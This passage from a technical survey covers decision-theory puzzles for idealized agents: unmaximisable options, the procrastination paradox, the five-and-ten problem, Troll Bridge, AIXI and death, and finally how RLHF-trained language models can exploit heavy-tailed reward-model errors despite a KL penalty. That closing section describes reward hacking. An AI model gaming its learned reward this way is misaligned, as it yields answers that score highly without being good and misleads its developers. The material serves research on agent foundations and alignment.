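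2. For any tolerance, continuity gives a number n such that any two histories with the same first n steps differ in utility by less than the tolerance. Two policies that agree for n steps therefore have values within the tolerance of each other.
3. For every n, the limit policy agrees for n steps with policies whose values are as close to the supremum as we like. Its own value must therefore equal the supremum.

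In the example, the policies "act at step 1", "act at step 2" and so on converge to "wait forever". Their values approach 1, but "wait forever" has value 0, so step 2 of the argument fails.

The restriction to finitely many actions matters too. In Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, a powerful being called Omega lets the agent name any real number r above 0 and gives it 1 − r units of utility. Omega also refunds any utility lost in choosing the number. The agent chooses only once, so far-off events play no part, but no choice is best because r/2 always gives more utility than r.

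### One more day in Hell

In Armstrong's main example, utility has no ceiling. God offers someone who has just died a day in Hell, followed by two days in Heaven and then Purgatory forever. Purgatory is midway between Heaven and Hell, so this is a good deal. When the day in Hell ends, God offers the same deal again, with the days in Heaven still owed, and again every day after that.

A day in Heaven counts as +1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0. Someone who accepts n deals and then stops spends n days in Hell and 2n in Heaven, for a total of n. Every further deal therefore adds 1 to the total. But someone who accepts every deal spends eternity in Hell, for a total of −∞.

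Armstrong uses the game with 1 − r to argue that the problem comes from having unlimited options, not from unbounded utility. He is right that a ceiling on utility doesn't guarantee a best option, but it does limit how much the agent can lose by picking a reasonable option. Acting at step 1,000 in the waiting example is at most 0.001 worse than any other policy. Leaving Hell after 1,000 deals is 999,000 units worse than leaving after a million, and the difference grows without limit as the later exit is pushed back further.

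Armstrong treats the agent as a physical system. A machine with fixed memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them must do best. The longest the agent can stay before leaving is related to its Busy Beaver number, which no program can compute in general. In practice, the agent might leave after counting up to the value of a very fast-growing function, or as soon as it loses count. If it doubts that it could make itself leave, it should refuse the first deal.

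This gives each machine a best policy, but that policy depends on the machine's memory as well as its preferences, so a little more memory would change it. If the agent can acquire memory while it is in Hell, the limit disappears. A commenter on the post objects that looking for such limits only avoids the real problem. This seems fair as a criticism of the theory, but less so as advice to an agent that has to act.

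### Satan's apple

The agent in Hell makes an obvious mistake if it evaluates each deal without considering which later deals it will accept. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives an example in which considering later choices doesn't seem to help. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take whichever she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible.

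Satan tells Eve to consider piece 1 by itself. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, piece 1 gives her more apple and she still doesn't have to leave. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave anyway and may as well have the extra apple. So she is better off taking piece 1 whichever others she takes. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave.

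Suppose the whole apple has a utility of 1, piece n is 1/2ⁿ of it, and leaving the Garden has a utility of −1,000. Taking the first n pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, but taking all of them is worth 1 − 1,000 = −999. Continuity fails at every history because, after any finite number of choices, Eve could still end up with finitely or infinitely many pieces.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject Satan's argument for the case where Eve has to make all her choices at once. They compare it with choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe. If one pair of trousers improves every outfit, the best outfit must include that pair. But this reasoning assumes that there is a best outfit, and Eve has no best set of pieces of apple. Taking none is better than taking infinitely many, and any finite set improves with one more piece. So even if each piece is worth taking with her other choices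 held fixed, it doesn't follow that she should take every piece.

The problem is harder if Eve chooses one piece at a time. If she can bind herself to a plan, such as taking the first million pieces and no more, she can stay in the Garden, though no plan is best. If she can't bind herself, a plan doesn't help, because after a million pieces she still has a good reason to take the next one. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that if she is sure her present choice has no influence on her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. They imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding for Eve whether to take one particular piece. No adviser can affect what the others do, so each should take his piece. On this view, Eve is rational and has to leave the Garden because she can't bind herself.

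This conclusion relies on causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it brings about. An evidential decision theorist would see a reason to refuse piece 37, because refusing would be evidence that similar advisers will refuse theirs. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) challenges the defence's assumption that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. It shows that this assumption has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. Even if Eve's choices are rational, she still loses the Garden by following her rule, and anyone free to choose a rule in advance would have reason to choose another.

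Binding also has to be extremely reliable. Suppose Eve commits to taking no more pieces but has a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece anyway, independently of the others. She will then take infinitely many pieces with probability 1. To avoid this, the chances of a slip would have to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also fail to take the best option when one exists. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study agents that can rewrite their own code and so must reason about what their future versions will do. Suppose such an agent wants a button to be pressed at some time but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code.

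In the procrastination paradox, an agent can achieve its goal by pressing a button now or at any later time. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found an argument that a later press will happen. The agent concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons in the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

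In the formal version, an untrusted part of the agent suggests an action, with a proof that it is at least as good as a default action. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if the proof is invalid or missing. Here the default is to press the button. Let T be the formal theory in which the agent proves things, and T′ the theory that its successor uses. The paradox relies on this assumption about trust, for every property φ that the theory can express:

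T proves that, for every whole number n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true.

The successor has the same code, so T′ is T, and T therefore proves that its own theorems are true. This lets the agent prove in T that waiting is as good as pressing. Its successor will either press, or wait because it has a proof in T that waiting is as good, and by assumption whatever T proves is true.

No consistent theory of this kind satisfies the assumption. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the assumption implies that T proves its own consistency. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. Since the assumption covers every φ, T proves everything, including that waiting is harmless.

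If the agent instead uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it can't prove that its own theorems are true (assuming ZFC is consistent). It finds no proof that waiting is as good as pressing, so it presses the button. But it also can't approve obviously safe changes to its code if the new version still relies on proofs in ZFC. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, and warn that a solution must not bring the paradox back.

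One attempt gives each successor a weaker theory. ZFC is T₀, and each later theory adds the assumption that the theorems of the one before it are true. An agent that starts with T₇ can hand over to a successor with T₆, and so on. After seven handovers, the last successor has only ZFC and has to press the button. This is safe, but the agent can't justify an eighth change to its code.

An endless series of theories, each proving that the next one's theorems are true, would remove this limit. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that all the theories in such a series have only nonstandard models, provided they include basic arithmetic. A nonstandard model contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number, so "the button goes down at step n" can be true for one of these even though the button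 never goes down at an ordinary step. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) notes that theories of this kind can be consistent yet prove falsehoods.

Fallenstein's alternative is for each theory to prove only that the next one is consistent. An endless series of such theories can avoid falsehoods, and it provides enough trust for goals such as "do not destroy the world". Any failure at that goal would happen at a particular step, so a finite calculation could show it. A consistent theory that can carry out the calculation can't also prove that the failure never happens. This approach doesn't work for the button, because no finite period of waiting shows that nobody will ever press it.

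With discounting, the weaker trust is enough to compare total rewards. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the rewards after any given step add at most the remaining discount weight, so a finite calculation can refute any false claim that one plan is at least as good as another. Fallenstein and Soares use this to let an agent justify an endless series of changes, provided that the rewards and weights are computable. But an agent that discounts the reward for pressing the button would rather press it today than tomorrow, so it no longer has the original goal.

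Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that real agents are unlikely to reason about the physical world entirely through formal proofs. But their informal argument only requires an agent to trust its successor's reasoning enough, and they report that a system using probabilities instead of proofs runs into almost the same paradox.

### Choosing where to stop

In the waiting example, discounting produces a best step. With a discount factor of g, waiting one more step is worthwhile only while t is less than 1/√(1 − g). The agent could instead skip discounting and accept any reward within a set distance of the limit, acting as soon as it can get one. Both rules lead to the same steps if the designer picks matching numbers (with discounting, each step in the table ties with the one after it):

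| Step at which the agent acts | Reward | Discount factor | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.001 |

Nothing in the problem singles out one row. Letting g approach 1 doesn't help, because the best step then increases without limit and no policy stays best. The guarantee that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists doesn't apply here, because it covers problems with finitely many states and this reward depends on a count that can grow forever.

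Lattimore and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if rewards are between 0 and 1, there are finitely many actions and observations, and the discount weights have a finite sum. They extend this to other weights if every policy's expected remaining reward tends to zero. This extension is too broad as stated, because the waiting example meets its condition but has no optimal policy. Each policy in that example collects at most one reward, so its remaining reward tends to zero even without discounting. For the extension to hold, expected remaining rewards would have to shrink to zero at a common rate across all policies.

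The form of discounting also matters. An agent that gives equal weight to the current step and the next, and none to later steps, always plans to act at the next step, so it never acts.

In the Hell example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per day leaves after 20 days, and one with 0.999 leaves after about 200. Discounting helps Eve less. If she makes her choices faster and faster, so that they all fit into an hour, discounting by clock time hardly changes her problem. If she discounts by the number of choices instead, the penalty of leaving the Garden comes after infinitely many choices and has no weight, so she takes every piece.

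When utility has a ceiling, the most reasonable remedy is to accept an option close to it. How close is a matter of judgement, but the agent can compare the possible loss with what is at stake in its other decisions. One commenter on Armstrong's post would set r to 1 divided by an enormous Busy Beaver number. When utility has no ceiling, no option can be near-best. Arntzenius and colleagues say that the agent can then only rank its options, unless someone sets an arbitrary threshold.

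Choosing at random doesn't remove the problem. In the waiting example, every step is worth less than 1, so any random choice of step has an average value below 1, and moving every possible step one later improves it. In Hell, an agent that refuses each deal with probability p accepts (1 − p)/p deals on average, which is 99 for p = 0.01 and 999 for p = 0.001. Lowering p always helps as long as p stays above 0, but at p = 0 the agent stays forever.

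When prizes are unbounded, a random choice can have infinite expected utility. For a game in which Omega pays any whole number the agent names, a commenter suggests writing down a 1, then flipping a coin until it lands tails and adding a zero for each head. The expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 10 + ⅛ × 100 + …, which diverges, so expected utility theory ranks this above naming any particular number. Armstrong replies that the agent could always do better by adding 1 to the result, just as the Petrograd game is better than the St. Petersburg game.

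An agent that commits in advance to a stopping point gets out of Hell if the commitment holds, but it still has to choose the number of days. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that has to choose between two equally attractive bales of hay with no reason to prefer either. The donkey loses nothing by choosing one bale over the other, whereas an agent that commits to a million days could have done better by committing to a million and one.

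## Actions of probability zero and histories that stop

Every option in the previous section had a value, even when no option was best. An option can also lack a value because the agent's beliefs leave the agent with nothing to average over. This happens when the agent is certain that it won't take an action, or when its hypotheses about the world stop making predictions partway through a history.

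### An average over nothing

Evidential decision theory weighs outcomes by their probability given the act, so with u for utility and o₁, o₂ and so on for the outcomes,

value of a = [u(o₁) × P(o₁ and a) + u(o₂) × P(o₂ and a) + …] / P(a)

Suppose an agent can take a ten-dollar note and believes that doing so will leave it with 10 dollars. If it assigns a probability of 0.2 to taking the note, the expected value of taking it is (10 × 0.2)/0.2 = 10. The value is still 10 if the probability is 0.001, but if the probability is 0, the value is 0/0, which is undefined.

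The value that fills the gap depends on what the small probability consists of. So far, the value has been 10 at every positive probability. But if the agent would take the note only when its circuits had failed, and a failure costs it 100 dollars, the value is −90 at every positive probability. Both sequences end with an agent that is certain it won't take the note, so its certainty doesn't determine which value to use.

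A program can be certain what it will do, though people rarely are. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that standard Bayesian theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. What a deterministic program outputs on a given input is a logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its own code and input gives its actual action a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0. An agent can also rule out actions by being certain of its own disposition. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) notes that an agent certain of its disposition to take one box can't condition on taking both, because it gives that action a probability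 of 0.

AIXI avoids this because it has no beliefs about its own actions. It chooses them from outside the environment, like someone playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about can't rely on this separation.

Zero probabilities can arise even without self-knowledge. If an agent thinks it is equally likely to take either of two actions at every step, each infinite sequence of actions has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½ × …, which is 0. For this reason, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) conditions only on actions up to the end of a finite lifetime.

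*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) lists the best-known ways to condition on events of probability zero: taking conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios, allowing infinitely small probabilities, or using a ranked series of probability measures. Any of these lets the agent hold a belief about what would follow an action it is sure to avoid, but none ensures that the belief is sensible. The agent could be certain that taking the note would cost it 90 dollars, and it would never find out otherwise because it never takes the note.

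### The five-and-ten problem

The five-and-ten problem shows how such a belief can arise from valid reasoning. An agent that cares only about money has to take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note. The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes the mistake informally. The agent knows that it is a money-optimizer, so it reasons that if it took the 5, the 5 would have to be worth more than the 10, and concludes that it should take the 5.

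In Demski and Garrabrant's formal version, the agent knows its own code and the code of its world, where it receives whichever note it takes. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. This looks safe, because no sentence with x greater than y should be provable.

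Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that S is provable. The agent's search then finds a proof, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5.
2. The world pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10. In ordinary logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
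4. So if S is provable, S is true.

This argument can be formalized in the agent's theory, because it concerns only what two short programs do. The theory therefore proves "if S is provable, then S". By Löb's theorem, which also underlies the procrastination paradox, it also proves S. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Every step of the argument is correct. S is true of this agent, but only because the agent acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent got into this problem by thinking for long enough.

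An agent with a limited proof search can still be affected by Löb's theorem, because the theorem has a bounded form, due to Andrew Critch. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma (a game where each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate). The program cooperates if it finds a proof, of at most about k symbols, that its opponent will cooperate. When the opponent is a copy of the program, that proof exists only if the search for it succeeds. For every k above some threshold, the search succeeds and both copies cooperate. The self-fulfilling proof is useful here, but it works by the same mechanism that costs the other agent five dollars.

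A different search order helps a little. If the agent tries short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds about what both actions lead to, it takes the 10, because the non-spurious proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that a spurious proof can also be short, and that its length hardly grows as the world becomes harder to predict. In a complicated enough world with the same payoffs, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

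### Uncertainty and forced exploration

Real hardware can fail, so perhaps no agent should be certain of its action. This uncertainty removes the division by zero, but not the bad belief. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose that a ray flips the agent's choice once in a million times, and that the damage costs it 100 dollars. If the agent normally takes the 5, it takes the 10 only when damaged, so it values the 10 at 10 − 100 = −90 and the 5 at 5. It is right to expect a loss whenever it sees itself taking the 10. But if it normally takes the 10, it values the 10 at 10 and the 5 at −95 by the same calculation. With either habit, the agent calculates that its usual choice is better, so it can't use conditional probabilities alone to decide which habit to have.

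Forced exploration gives the agent better data by making it take each action with some small probability ε, regardless of the value it assigns to the action. With ε = 0.01 in the example, a cosmic ray is involved in only about one in ten thousand of the cases where the agent takes the 10. The value of the 10 therefore rises from −90 to about 9.99, and the agent learns to take it. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, because it could then treat those cases separately and learn nothing from them about its normal choices.

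Even unpredictable exploration can mislead an agent about the consequences of its actions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. If the applicant steals once, at random, the interviewer might not punish it, either because they couldn't foresee it or because they dismiss it as an accident. The applicant needs to know that a settled habit of stealing would lose them the job, but a single random theft doesn't test that.

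For agents that reason by proof, the counterpart of exploration is the chicken rule, which makes the agent take an action at once if it proves that it won't. A sound theory, one that proves only truths, can therefore never prove that the agent won't take some action, since the agent would immediately make that false. The rule also blocks the spurious proof above, where step 3 has to establish that the agent doesn't take the 10. If the agent's theory were inconsistent, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the 10, and the rule would then make the agent take it. Establishing step 3 would therefore require the theory to rule out its own inconsistency, which a consistent theory can't do, by Gödel's theorem.

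The forum post *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* proposes a way around the chicken rule. Its agent pictures the number it is going to choose just before choosing. The agent might prove from a brain scan that it will picture a 5, without first proving that it will choose the 5. If it then supposes that it chooses the 10, it must also picture a 10. This contradicts the scan result, so anything can be proved from that supposition. The example seems to need an agent that finds the proof about the picture but misses the proof, one short step further on, that it won't choose the 10. A slightly longer search would find that second proof and trigger the chicken rule.

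### Troll Bridge

The forum post *Troll Bridge* presents a more serious objection, which it credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent would gain 10 units by crossing a bridge and 0 by staying put. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will lose 10 units.

In the version with probabilities, the agent is certain of everything it can prove. It follows the chicken rule, so it crosses if it assigns crossing probability 0, and stays if it assigns staying probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

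1. Suppose that B is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of B, so the expected utility of crossing can't have been higher than that of staying.
3. The agent can therefore only have crossed because it gave crossing a probability of 0.
4. The troll punishes exactly this, so the agent gets −10.

So if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem B is provable, and the agent, now certain that crossing means disaster, stays.

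It would stay even if it stood to lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion, because it is certain of the explosion however reliable it thinks its logic is. One would expect an agent that can't be sure of its own logic to give the explosion only some probability and weigh it against the 10 units.

Exploration doesn't help the agent if the troll also counts a random crossing as dumb. According to the post, an agent using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, might cross safely many times, collecting 10 units each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which does no logical reasoning, can start out optimistic and keep crossing.

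People disagree about whether the agent has made a mistake. A commenter on the post retells the argument so that it sounds sane: if I crossed, I must have proved that crossing is good, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. This is a good defence of an agent that acts only on proofs, and the post accepts that such an agent has reason to stay. It works less well for the agent with probabilities, which could have crossed as a calculated risk. A reply in the comments compares the argument to rejecting a chess move because only a bad player would make it, when a player has to work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is bad.

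The post ends with a dilemma, because agents without the chicken rule fall for spurious proofs in problems as simple as choosing the larger banknote, while agents with the rule fall for the proof about the bridge. The second failure happens only in a much stranger situation, so keeping the rule seems better until somebody finds a replacement.

### What would have happened otherwise

A replacement would have to specify what an agent should suppose when it considers an action that it won't take. Causal decision theory does this without dividing by the action's probability, so that probability can be 0. The agent represents the world as a network of causes, removes the links leading into its action, sets the action to the one it is considering, and traces the effects.

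Soares and Fallenstein object that someone has to decide which part of the network is "the action". In an accurate description of a computer, many transistors carry out the action. A model that lumps them into a single node may leave out, for example, that some decisions take more computing and overheat the machine. The method also treats exact copies of the agent as independent of it. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If the other copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1. So both defect and get 1 each, although they were bound to act alike and could have got 2 each by cooperating. Many decision theorists accept this result, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

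Other replies focus on the word "if". A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blames the five-and-ten problem on using the "if" of logic, which makes a statement true whenever its first part is false, instead of the "if" in "what would happen if". The forum post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* argues that an agent mustn't infer how good an option is from the supposition that it chose the option. Both diagnoses seem right, but neither is yet a procedure that an agent could run. Demski and Garrabrant explain why the problem looks easy from outside. Whoever sets up the puzzle has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can try different agents in its place, while the agent has to find that separation from the inside.

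Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and offers two logics that remain consistent. These logics avoid Löb's theorem, but an agent using them would still need to know what to suppose about the actions it rejects. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses expected utility instead of proofs to study when an agent would choose to keep its own way of deciding, a question on which Löb's theorem had hindered earlier work. It sketches positive results for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it made its observations.

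In work on universal agents, the problem has become one of learning. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution to predict both its own actions and its percepts. This distribution gives every finite history a positive probability, so 0/0 never arises. But joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial environment in which the reward at each step, 0 or 1, equals the action. If the actions follow a certain uncomputable sequence, the probability joint AIXI gives to the true rewards so far shrinks to zero. AIXI avoids this failure because it gives that environment a fixed share of its prior. It isn't known whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence of actions.

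Self-AIXI models itself and its environment separately. It looks one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own actions after that. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that an equation in the original Self-AIXI paper values an action without updating on it. Taken literally, the equation would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist for one step, while the corrected definition makes it an evidential one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats the evidential behaviour as an advantage, because an agent that learns from its own actions can use them to predict agents similar to itself.

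Demski and Garrabrant say they don't expect intelligent machines to get into difficulties by predicting their own actions. They are concerned that nobody can write down what people do when they choose the ten-dollar note, even when everything about the world is known.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Joint AIXI has trouble with the copying environment, but it learns this and every other deterministic, computable environment if it rescales its predictions at every step so that they add up to 1. The predictions need rescaling because the probabilities in a universal distribution add up to less than 1.

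Some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so a universal agent has to include them among its hypotheses. After some history, such a hypothesis might give one percept a probability of 0.6 and the only other percept 0.3. The missing 0.1 is called the semimeasure loss, after semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1.

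Without a next percept, the agent never acts again, so the missing probability can naturally be read as a chance of death. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that an agent maximising expected reward behaves as if the missing probability led to a state that it can never leave and where every reward is 0. This doesn't have to be programmed in, because a history that stops adds no further rewards to the sum, which has the same effect as adding zeros.

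### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter, in their work on giving AIXI a utility function, use a small example of this. In the perilous environment, action 1 pays a reward of 1 and action 2 pays a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a ½ chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The discount weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1. An agent that always takes action 1 gets

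1 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 1

An agent that always takes action 2 receives its first reward with probability ½, its second with probability ¼, and so on. Its value is

2 × (½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ⅛ × ⅛ + …) = 2 × ⅓ = ⅔

So the safe policy is better. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 × 1 = −2 and the risky one is worth −1 × ⅓ = −⅓, so the agent now prefers the action that may kill it.

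Adding the same constant to every outcome's utility leaves preferences unchanged, but here the rewards after death stay at 0 when the designer subtracts 3 from the others. The safe policy loses the full 3 units, while the risky policy loses only 1 because the agent is alive for only a third of the total weight. If the designer represented death explicitly and subtracted 3 from its reward too, the risky policy would be worth −7/3 and the order would stay the same. The rewards don't have to be negative for the preference to flip. The two policies tie when the designer subtracts ½, and any larger amount favours the risky one.

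Martin and colleagues prove a general version for agents that know their environment. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids any action that means certain death, as long as some alternative is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. The choice between rewards from 0 to 1 and rewards from −1 to 0 therefore determines whether the agent avoids death or seeks it, even if the designer thinks the two ranges are equivalent.

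They suggest using this as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They admit that a suicidal agent is also dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a hard design problem.

An agent that has to learn its environment also treats its own survival as evidence that the environment is safe, even when it isn't. A risky environment can be paired with a safe twin that produces the same percepts, with the probabilities rescaled so that the history never stops. Each time the agent survives a step that had a ½ chance of killing it, the odds of the twin over the risky environment double, so ten such steps multiply them by 1,024. The odds never fall, because the only evidence for the risky environment would be the agent's own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its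 chance of dying tends to zero along the history it experiences, even if the true chance doesn't.

AIXI comes to treat a risk as safe only after taking it and surviving. If it never jumps off a cliff, for example, the two environments give it the same observations, so it continues to believe that the jump could be fatal.

### Ignorance instead of death

A program that stops printing may simply make no further predictions, rather than predict the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of dying, and they propose interpreting the missing probability as ignorance. Under this interpretation, the hypothesis allows all continuations of the history but does not assign probabilities to them.

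The agent then needs a rule for averaging with incomplete probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a utility that is never negative, it is

value = ∫ P(utility is at least b) db, from b = 0 upwards

When the probabilities are complete, this equals the ordinary expectation. When they are incomplete, the missing probability counts towards a level b only if every possible continuation reaches that level. The result is the lowest expected utility among all the ways of filling in the missing probability, so the agent prepares for the worst case.

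In the perilous environment, every reward is at least 1, so every complete history has a utility of at least 1. Levels up to 1 therefore have a probability of 1. An agent that always takes action 2 is sure of reaching levels between 1 and 1½ only if it gets its first reward, which has probability ½. It is sure of levels between 1½ and 1¾ only if it gets its first two, which has probability ¼. The total is

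1 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + … = 4/3

This beats the safe policy's value of 1. The pessimistic agent takes the risky action because the worst continuation it considers possible is a reward of 1 at every step, and the safe policy gets no more than that. Subtracting 3 from the rewards no longer affects the choice, since it lowers both values by 3. But the choice now depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible, including any that never occur in this environment.

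| Reading of the missing probability | Possible rewards | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Death | −2, −1 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Worst case | 1, 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Worst case | −2, −1 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Worst case | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | −3, −2, −1 | −2 | −7/3 |

If 0 is added to the list of possible rewards, the agent chooses the safe action again. It then assigns the risky policy the same value as under the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings always give equal values when 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, because the worst possible future is then an endless run of zeros, which is worth the same as death. AIXI's usual value function is therefore a special case of the worst-case rule, and an agent with rewards from 0 to 1 behaves the same way on either reading.

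The worst-case rule has an advantage in computability. Suppose the utility function is continuous and never negative, and a program can approximate both the utilities and the environment's probabilities from below, meaning it can produce lower bounds that rise towards the true values. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can then approximate the value of the best policy in the same way. Under the death reading, this can fail when rewards are negative, because each further stretch of life the program discovers may lower the total.

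The gain is modest. The lower bounds approach the true value, but the program can't compute how close they are. Earlier methods for approximating AIXI need only a weaker property, so the theorem doesn't directly improve on them, though it can help prove that a version of AIXI with limited computing time converges.

The worst-case rule also can't describe an agent that prefers death to some of the lives it might have had, because the rule always assigns a stopped history the utility of its worst continuation. Martin and colleagues describe suicidal agents of this kind, and the safeguard they propose wouldn't work on an agent that used the rule.

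Ignorance alone is not a reason for pessimism either, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge. They mention rescaling as a possible alternative, if someone can justify it philosophically. Rescaling the perilous environment on its own removes the danger and makes the risky policy worth 2. The same policy under the same hypothesis can thus be worth ⅔, 4/3 or 2, depending on how the agent interprets a program that has stopped printing.

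## Learned rewards with heavy tails

Every agent discussed so far has had a utility function that somebody wrote down. Nobody can write down a full rule for what makes a language model's answer good, so developers usually have a second model learn one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

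A learned score always contains some error, so a model that searches hard enough for high scores may find answers that the reward model overrates instead of good ones. To prevent this, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, since the reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. Whether the penalty works depends on how quickly scores become rarer as they get more extreme.

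### The penalty for drifting

The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the starting model gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the trained model gives it with probability P(x), then

KL = the sum, over all answers x, of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence is 0 if the two models behave identically, and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat. Suppose the trained model gives only the top-scoring 1% of the starting model's answers, in the same proportions as before. Each of these answers is now 100 times as probable, so the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Training tries to maximise

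average reward − β × KL

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.

Each logarithm in the sum is multiplied by P(x), so an answer that remains rare adds very little, however much its probability has risen. Raising an answer's probability from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹¹ makes it a billion times as likely but adds only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats.

### High reward for almost no penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a heavy-tailed reward can make the KL penalty useless. A reward is heavy-tailed if, under the starting model, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, for any target reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within that divergence of the starting model. If true quality has a light tail, the policy's answers are hardly better than the starting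 model's. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

For example, suppose that the starting model's answers have a reward above t with probability 1/t², for every t from 1 upwards. The average reward is 2, and one answer in 10¹² has a reward above a million. Now raise the combined probability of those answers to 10⁻⁵, and lower all the others slightly to make room. This adds at least 10⁻⁵ × 10⁶ = 10 to the average reward. (It actually adds about 20, because rewards above a million average two million.) The KL divergence is

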